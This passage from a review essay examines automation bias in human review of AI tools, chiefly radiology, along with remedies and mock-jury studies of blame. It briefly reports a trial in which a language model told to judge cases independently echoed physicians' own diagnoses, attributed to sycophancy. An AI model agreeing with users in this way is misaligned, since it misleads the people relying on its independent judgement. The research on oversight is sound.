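People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it, but made almost no errors on other samples. They also showed its bias on samples the AI had never judged. In the third experiment, participants working alone saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Those who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among those who had not used it yet.

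In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, but many of them still relied on it. Even people who had first practiced by classifying 40 samples alone followed the AI's errors as soon as its recommendations appeared.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start examining the samples properly again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers. The third experiment favours the second explanation, because errors did not fall significantly when the AI was switched off. Learning a wrong rule is different from deskilling, which comes from lack of practice.

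The unaided phase was part of the same session, so these experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts for weeks, and the participants were not clinicians. But some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond this task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves across several kinds of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

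If the effect lasts, an opinion recorded before the reviewer sees the tool's output is less independent than it looks. A radiologist who has spent a year with software that misses one kind of faint bleed may have learned to overlook it. Both would then miss the bleed even if the radiologist read the scan first. An audit of how often staff and the tool make the same errors could also give different results before and after staff start using the tool, even if the tool has not changed.

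### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of giving the tool too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and also treated them as independent of what they already knew, which is the correlation neglect described earlier. A radiologist might make both mistakes at once, discounting the software in general but still taking its agreement as fresh evidence when both are relying on the same image.

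In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion for a table from BlackBerry. Recognising that it was correct required knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. People who don't understand a case can wrongly accept or reject the tool's answer, depending on whether it looks right.

Becoming more suspicious does not solve this. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with less favourable views of it caught more of the tool's errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. More than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the same scepticism could do more harm than good.

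People can also avoid algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms outperform humans, according to research cited by Beck and colleagues. Romeo and Conti report that the timing of errors especially affects experts, and that a bad first impression can leave them with lasting distrust.

### Whether expertise and explanations help

Romeo and Conti conclude that experts are generally less prone to automation bias but not immune. They reviewed the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which wrong suggestions badly misled trainees. Very experienced radiologists in the same experiment lost less accuracy, falling from 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so these figures do not show how often a real product misleads radiologists.

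In the mammography study, less experienced radiologists more often accepted a suggestion that overstated the risk of cancer, but omission errors were similar at all levels of experience. This is discouraging for the missed bleed, where the software made no suggestion for the radiologist to question.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study of skin diagnosis, led by Orson Xu, with nearly 800 participants ranging from the general public to primary care physicians. When the AI explained its answers in fluent prose, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, though they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But the physicians in Qazi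 and colleagues' trial did follow wrong advice, so a medical qualification is not enough protection on its own.

Knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the task, may affect how much people rely on its advice. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 9,000 people identifying aircraft. Those who knew little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it appropriately. A short course might therefore leave staff overconfident, but Qazi and colleagues' trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

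Explanations often increase trust without improving accuracy. In one study in the review, heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies found that complex explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Offering several types of explanation did not help people spot errors either.

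One exception was a study in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance, but only under certain conditions. People found them most worthwhile when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. People can quickly check a route drawn through a maze against the walls, but a radiologist given a fluent paragraph about why a scan is normal still has to search the whole image to find out whether it is true.

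## What keeps reviewers watchful, and what has failed

Making reviewers suspicious of a tool is easier than making them better at spotting its mistakes. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice without helping them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. A good remedy has to help reviewers reject more of the tool's errors without rejecting much more of its correct advice.

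### Making reviewers accountable

The classic experiments on accountability used a simplified flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a version with 80 students. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced these events, but it missed 6 out of 100 and gave 6 wrong instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

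Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions. Students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests making people answer for the result might help.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit were less prone to automation bias when they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both omission and commission errors fell, according to Wilkins's 2019 evidence review, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence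 of an Authority Figure*.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they already felt so responsible for flying safely that an experimenter could add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

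Later studies are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Wilkins told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after playing a computer game with an automated partner. This changed how they played even with no authority figure present, but the game did not test whether they caught the partner's errors. Wilkins also noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. Radiologists who have had to explain their readings for five years may behave differently from those newly required to do so.

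Telling people that a decision is theirs may not be enough to keep them watchful. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, emphasising that users were responsible for the final choice did not help. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility from accountability. An on-screen notice can assign responsibility without giving reviewers any reason to expect questions about their decisions.

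Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a more direct test with modern tools. About 400 people will forecast demand for products, most of them with an AI's advice. Some will learn that they answer for the AI's errors, and others that a separate analytics team does. A second experiment of similar size will separate three parts of accountability: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The main measure is the weight that people give to the advice:

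weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)

Someone who first forecasts sales of 100, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A lower weight is an improvement only if the advice is poor, so the researchers will also measure forecast accuracy. The registration lists the trial as ongoing until December 2027 and gives no results.

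### Answering for the process or the outcome

An organisation can judge reviewers by whether their decisions turned out right or by how they reached them. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, asks which kind of scrutiny produces better judgements. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know what their audience thought. It also helped more when the audience cared about how people reached a decision than when it cared only about the outcome.

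Holding students accountable for outcomes worked in the flight-simulator experiments, but the gauges there were always right, so a student who checked them would nearly always get the right result. Radiologists have no such gauge, and one who searches a scan carefully can still miss a faint bleed. A second radiologist who accepts everything from software that is right 99% of the time will be right on 990 of 1,000 scans without looking at any. A hospital that judged them only on accuracy might well prefer the second radiologist.

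Judging the process avoids this problem, but staff can learn to produce the paperwork of a careful check without doing one. It would be useful to ask them questions that are hard to answer without having looked, such as which parts of a scan they found difficult to read if they are radiologists.

### When agreeing with the tool is the safe choice

Accountability can backfire if people expect more blame for overriding the tool than for agreeing with it. Suppose a reviewer expects 10 units of blame for wrongly overriding a tool and 4 for wrongly accepting its answer. If the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool is wrong, the expected blame is:

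- for agreeing, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4
- for overriding, 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

With these figures, the reviewer is better off accepting an answer that is probably wrong, unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. Raising both penalties in proportion would not change this threshold, so a stricter regime could leave reviewers just as reluctant to override the tool.

The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* argues that staff who fear blame for a bad result may find it safest to follow the tool closely and then say that they did what it recommended. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also lists attempts to avoid responsibility among the possible causes of overreliance. Neither supplies an experiment that isolates this explanation. The studies by Burdick and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because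 participants were accountable for their accuracy or performance and faced no extra penalty for a mistaken override.

Some indirect evidence comes from a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, described by Wilkins, in which people who expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed either thought about the issue in more complex ways or shifted their views. A radiologist whose manager is known to trust the software could respond either way. Agreeing with the software may also offer some legal protection, since mock jurors sided with the patient slightly less often when the software had also missed the bleed.

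If this explanation is right, a hospital that asks radiologists to justify only their overrides is teaching them to agree with the software. It could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the radiologist accepted the software's answer. Dharanikota and Ilango's second experiment should help show whether blame has a different effect from monitoring.

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

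A judge-first workflow, in which reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, is meant to prevent anchoring. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with people in Spain who judged defendants' guilt with help from an AI that gave wrong assessments. The wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgement.

The trial of AI as a first or second opinion, mentioned earlier, provides less support. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, analysed the work of 70 physicians on up to six written cases. Overall scores were similar whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

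The AI scored about 90% on its own, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians used good advice, and physicians who stuck to their first opinion would have scored lower. The result therefore does not show that judging first leaves physicians more exposed to bad advice. Among those who judged first, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

Everett and colleagues also found that when physicians judge a case first, the tool's answer can become less independent. Physicians in this workflow pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper, quotes the instruction for the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input. To check whether the instruction worked, the researchers compared the model's output in 29 cases from each workflow with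 diagnoses physicians had made alone.

| Model's output | Model had not seen a physician's answer | Model had seen the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Included all of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The researchers had not planned this analysis and the sample was small, but the difference in diagnoses is large, at 1 case out of 29 compared with 14. They suggest the cause may be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can arise when developers train models on human ratings of their answers. A physician who made a mistake and then saw it on the model's list could easily take this as confirmation.

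A hospital can avoid this by giving the model only the case and hiding each answer until both are complete. If the answers differ, Amoei and colleagues advise sending the case to a second clinician who has seen neither, because routinely deferring to one side would defeat the purpose of keeping the answers independent.

The most worrying result for judge-first workflows comes from a trial of heart-sound diagnosis published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify the sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

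Requiring one group to form a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, that group scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

The physicians didn't always accept the AI's answers. All of its answers in the final block were wrong, so anyone who accepted every one would have scored zero. But the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block, which may have made the physicians' own first judgements worse. Judging first protects a reviewer only if the first judgement is right and the reviewer sticks to it. Neely does not report how accurate the first judgements were, or whether chance could explain the 13-point gap between such small groups.

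The trial is still a good reason not to make judging first the only safeguard. It tested an abrupt failure in one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Cognitive forcing is a broader family of techniques that make people stop and think before settling on an answer.

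### Warnings, prompts and training

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. They reused their tissue-sample task. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample and was later switched off. The table shows how often people misclassified that type.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, alone |
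|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

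The only clear difference between groups in the first experiment was in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when people told about the AI's 20% error rate made fewer errors than people told nothing. The results also suggest that "20% wrong" works better than the equivalent "80% correct", but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, a general warning reduced errors, but in the third, a larger replication, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly while the AI was on. Both did far worse than people without AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped after the AI was switched off, because only the unwarned group still made significantly different numbers of errors from people who had never used it. This is weak evidence, since the two groups did not differ significantly from each other in that phase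 either.

In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed many of its errors, yet they estimated afterwards that 22% of its advice had been wrong, more than the true figure of 17%. Not knowing the error rate therefore can't be the whole problem. Reviewers also need to know which advice to doubt, and they can't learn that from a warning that some of it is wrong.

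More specific training did somewhat better in another of Skitka's flight-simulator experiments, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) |
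|---|---|
| Could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Neither an order to check the aid nor the on-screen prompt had a significant effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because the aid gives no instruction for people to check when it misses an event. Such training might therefore help radiologists question a false mark on a scan but do little to help them notice a bleed that the tool left unmarked.

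Adding a second person did not help either. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, but they watched the same display with the same aid, and one also had to do multiplication problems. Two radiologists who read a scan separately have a better chance of catching each other's errors.

### Feedback and seeded test cases

Reviewers may pay more attention when they quickly find out whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Combining a 20-cent bonus with instant feedback made them reject faulty advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. Because the experiment introduced both together, it can't show which one mattered. Feedback seems the more likely cause, since the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no meaningful effect.

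Most workplaces can't provide instant feedback because nobody yet knows the right answer. A radiologist may learn of a missed bleed weeks later or never. To get around this, an organisation can seed the normal workload with cases that contain known errors and record whether reviewers catch them. Airport security already uses a similar method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows the screener whether they spotted them.

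For the radiologist, a seeded case could be an old scan with a confirmed bleed, shown without the software's mark. It tests whether staff catch the tool's errors while using it, which the paired-error audit can't do because it measures the errors staff and the tool make when working separately. Neely recommends measuring how often reviewers catch seeded errors and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* also calls for tests of whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system.

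Seeding also makes errors more common, which should make reviewers more willing to believe they have found one. In the earlier example, software was wrong on 1 scan in 100, and a suspicious shadow raised the chance of an error to about 9%. If seeding doubled the error rate to 2 in 100, the same shadow would raise that chance to about 17%.

Measuring a catch rate takes many cases. If a department seeds one error per 100 scans, it needs 5,000 scans to include 50 seeded errors. If radiologists catch 40 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to show that a department is barely checking, but not to rank individual radiologists after a few weeks.

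Test cases with obvious errors would make reviewers look more watchful than they are, and test cases can't include errors that nobody has discovered. The organisation also needs to count how often reviewers reject correct advice, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by flagging everything. It must also remove every seeded case before it can affect a real patient's care.

### Time to check

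Even a willing reviewer needs time to check a case. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists time to assess the output as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard, and suggest design strategies to support it.

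PsyPost describes another experiment in which half of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit generally reduced accuracy, and participants still relied heavily on the AI. The result fits the case for limiting caseloads, but a short puzzle session can't show how many scans a radiologist can safely review in a shift.

A department can at least check whether its targets are possible. If a careful reading takes six minutes, a radiologist can complete 80 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A target of 120 leaves four minutes per scan, so the department has in effect decided that radiologists will rely on the software. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took roughly ten and a half minutes when the AI went first and about a minute longer when participants did, although this difference was not statistically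 significant across all participants. If an organisation adopts a judge-first workflow without reducing caseloads, staff may enter a hasty first opinion to get to the tool's answer.

When there isn't time to check every case closely, Amoei and colleagues suggest concentrating on cases with warning signs instead of reviewing a fixed share. The warning signs include rare or urgent conditions, unsupported citations, and answers that change when the model reruns the same case. This uses time more efficiently, but it would miss a confident, consistent error on an ordinary-looking scan, so a department would still need to check some cases at random.

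| Remedy | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy or performance | Fewer omission and commission errors among students in a flight simulator | Imposed accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots; may encourage agreement if overrides attract more blame |
| Telling reviewers that the decision is theirs | Did not help in a hiring experiment | May give reviewers no reason to expect questions |
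| Judging first | Reduced the harm from wrong advice in a mock legal task | No improvement in the heart-sound trial; a language model may copy the reviewer's answer if it sees it |
| Warnings about AI error | Reduced errors in two experiments | No significant reduction in a third; do not identify which advice is wrong |
| Training about specific errors | Cut commission errors by about a third | No effect on omission errors; tested on students in a simulator |
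| Orders or prompts to verify | No significant effect in a flight simulator | Easy to ignore when they appear with every instruction |
| Instant feedback with a bonus | Doubled the rejection of faulty advice on puzzles | Effects not separated; the right answer is rarely available at once in real work |
| Seeded test cases | Directly measure how often reviewers catch known errors | Need many cases; cannot include errors that nobody has discovered |
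| Caseload limits | A 30-second limit reduced accuracy on puzzles | Does not establish a safe number of cases per shift |

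## Who is blamed when the reviewer and the tool both err

Reviewers have a reason to agree with a tool if they expect more blame for overriding it. Whether they are right depends on how jurors, managers and the public assign blame after a mistake. Researchers usually study this with vignettes, short invented stories followed by questions about who was at fault.

In a vignette, the person, the tool or both may make the mistake. When only a decision-support tool errs, the mistake usually harms nobody because the reviewer corrects it. Evidence on blame for errors made by the machine alone therefore comes mainly from studies of machines that act by themselves, such as self-driving cars.

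### Cars with two drivers

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian, so only the backup erred. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both erred.

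In the second experiment, 382 people read about a car whose driving was shared by a person and a machine. They rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. For the machine, they rated either the car or its maker. The table shows average ratings estimated from a statistical model of this experiment.

| Who erred | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person, as backup | 82 | 21 |
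| Only the machine, as backup | 25 | 79 |
| Both, with the machine driving and the person as backup | 68 | 57 |
| Both, with the person driving and the machine as backup | 75 | 51 |

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver heavily, and they blamed a machine about as much as a person. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the person. The case in the third row is the closest to a reviewer approving a tool's mistake.

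The person's rating was also lower when both erred, but this doesn't show that the machine's mistake excused the person. The driver who erred alone had steered into the pedestrian, while the drivers who erred along with the machine had only failed to turn away, which may seem less bad.

The first experiment, with 786 people, offers a cleaner comparison because the machine behaved identically in each version. When both drivers erred, having a person as the other driver reduced the machine's blame. Its blame score was 68 with another machine as its partner, 57 with a person as the backup and 53 with a person as the main driver.

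The gap in blame between the person and the machine varied widely across experiments. It was about 17 points in the first two and 11 in one that presented the crash as a newspaper article. When Awad and colleagues repeated the newspaper version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points. They warn that juries may go too easy on carmakers when both the person and the machine err, but such a small gap only weakly supports that warning.

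### When the radiologist and the software both miss

The missed brain bleed was one of two cases in a mock-jury experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. In the other, a patient died after a radiologist missed lung cancer on a CT scan. The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The bleed case was read by 652 people and the cancer case by 682. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported how many in each group sided with the patient.

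| What participants read about AI | Missed bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were less likely to side with the patient against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when it had found it. The difference was 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. This does not necessarily mean that the AI's mistake excuses the radiologist's.

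But the differences from a radiologist who had used no AI were only 6 and 2 points, and even the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Each group had about 130 people, so the result for the bleed is consistent with anything from an 18-point drop to a 6-point rise. There is therefore no good evidence that a wrong AI made the radiologist look better, although a correct one made the radiologist look worse.

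Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, although the effect was smaller for lung cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it doesn't.

Participants may also have had a different reason for leniency with each error rate. Dismissing a flag seems more reasonable if half of the AI's flags are false alarms. If only 1% of the scans the AI clears are abnormal, participants may assume that it rarely misses anything and that this bleed must have been hard to see.

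That second inference can be badly wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 20 scans but is right about only 10 of them. Of the 980 scans it clears, 10 show a bleed. That is only about 1% of the cleared scans, but the software has missed half the bleeds. A jury that heard only the 1% figure could greatly overestimate how good the software was, and therefore how hard the scan was to read.

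### Following or rejecting advice about treatment

Observers also prefer doctors who follow AI advice about treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In every version, a doctor consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose, and the dose the doctor chose harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

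| Dose the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the chosen dose, whichever dose that was. They gave the lowest ratings when the doctor rejected advice to give the standard dose, since that went against both the AI and normal practice. Every version of the experiment included AI advice, so it can't show whether doctors who follow bad advice seem more reasonable than doctors who make the same mistake without AI.

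### Reading the scan twice

A radiologist who disagrees with a correct AI may be blamed less if they first read the scan without it. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study in *Nature Health*, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They told 282 mock jurors that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, so only the radiologist erred.

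*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the study, reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. Of the 140 people told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient.

Jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist missed the bleed both times. They may have given credit for the extra care or for forming an independent opinion, but the experiment can't separate these explanations because the version with two readings added both. Still, it suggests that having radiologists judge a scan before they see the AI's output could protect them from blame even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

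AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. It might help less, because the radiologist wouldn't have contradicted a correct AI.

### Working with an AI or with a colleague

People hold a worker more responsible for a team's mistake if the other member of the team is an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Each participant read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI. An internal audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, without identifying which member had made it.

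Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible the employee was relative to the other team member. Some imagined themselves as the employee, while others judged someone else.

| Team's mistake | Employee | Rating with a colleague | Rating with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 1) | Participant | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified financial information (2) | Someone else | 51 | 65 |
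| Wrong file numbers (2) | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay (3) | Participant | 48 | 59 |
| Discriminatory lending (4) | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
| Discriminatory lending (4) | Participant | 45 | 56 |

The employee's rating was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI. It rose even when participants judged themselves and could have blamed the AI. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

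Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, the AI raised the employee's rating by an average of 12.2 points, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. Beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the increase. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments.

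These results apply most directly to cases where nobody can tell who made the mistake. But when a reviewer approves a tool's wrong recommendation, both mistakes are usually on record.

### Having a choice

People may blame a person for a machine's mistake simply because the person could have taken over. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied mistakes that machines made by themselves. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and severely hurt two drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the others that it had a manual mode the owner had chosen not to use.

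Participants condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but less so when there was a manual mode. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, a stock-picking program and an AI radiologist that mistook an early tumour for healthy tissue.

Arnestad and colleagues found that people blame a user more for an accident when the system has a manual mode, even if the user had no time or ability to use it. They see the user as more of a cause of the accident and find it easier to imagine how the user could have prevented it. A hospital that lets radiologists override its software but gives them no time to check the output may therefore shift blame onto them without making patients safer.

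Reviewers themselves may feel less responsible when they have little choice. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and software left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash, so any response people chose was a mistake that the software had allowed.

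People with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Even a choice between two actions was therefore enough to preserve people's sense of responsibility. People could also reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

Those with one option did not hold the software's developer more responsible than the others did. If reviewers react the same way, those whose hospital only lets them accept or reject a single recommendation could feel less responsible without seeing anyone else as more responsible. Observers might still blame them because they could have rejected the recommendation.

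### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement over who is blamed reflects how much control the person had. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians, who usually make the final decision, as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In Arnestad and colleagues' stories, the machines acted by themselves, and participants held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the person.

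In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 people one of three versions of a legal case that ended badly. The participants rated how responsible the reviewer and the AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| AI's role | Reviewer's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
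| Recommended a decision | Could check, change or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Looked mainly for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Nyilasy and colleagues found that working with an AI made people look more responsible, but they changed only who the employee worked with. Liu and Li also reduced the reviewer's control, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Because Liu and Li changed several features at once, their experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

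Blame also depends on how much control the machine has. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which people and machines acted independently. Their 628 participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI or a person told the other to make money, and the one who received the instruction decided to hack bank accounts. Participants mostly blamed whoever did the hacking. Machines may therefore receive less blame for shared errors mainly when people think someone else was in charge.

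People's expectations of each party also affect blame. Mock jurors who expect AI to be nearly perfect may think a radiologist had no good reason to disagree with it. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, found that people blamed an AI less for a wrong classification when it came with an explanation, and that blame depended on whether someone seemed obliged and able to prevent the mistake. An explanation might therefore increase a reviewer's blame if it makes the tool's mistake look easy to spot.

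Finally, the experiments measured different things. Most of Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments used sliders that divided responsibility between two parties, so the person's share could rise just because the other party's fell. Suppose people would give an employee 70 points of blame in either case, but would give a human colleague 70 points and an AI only 40. The employee's share would be 50% with the colleague and 64% with the AI, even though people blamed the employee equally in both cases. This could explain why people hold workers more responsible when they work with AI, while mock jurors treat a radiologist about the same whether the AI also missed the bleed or was never used.

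### From vignettes to verdicts

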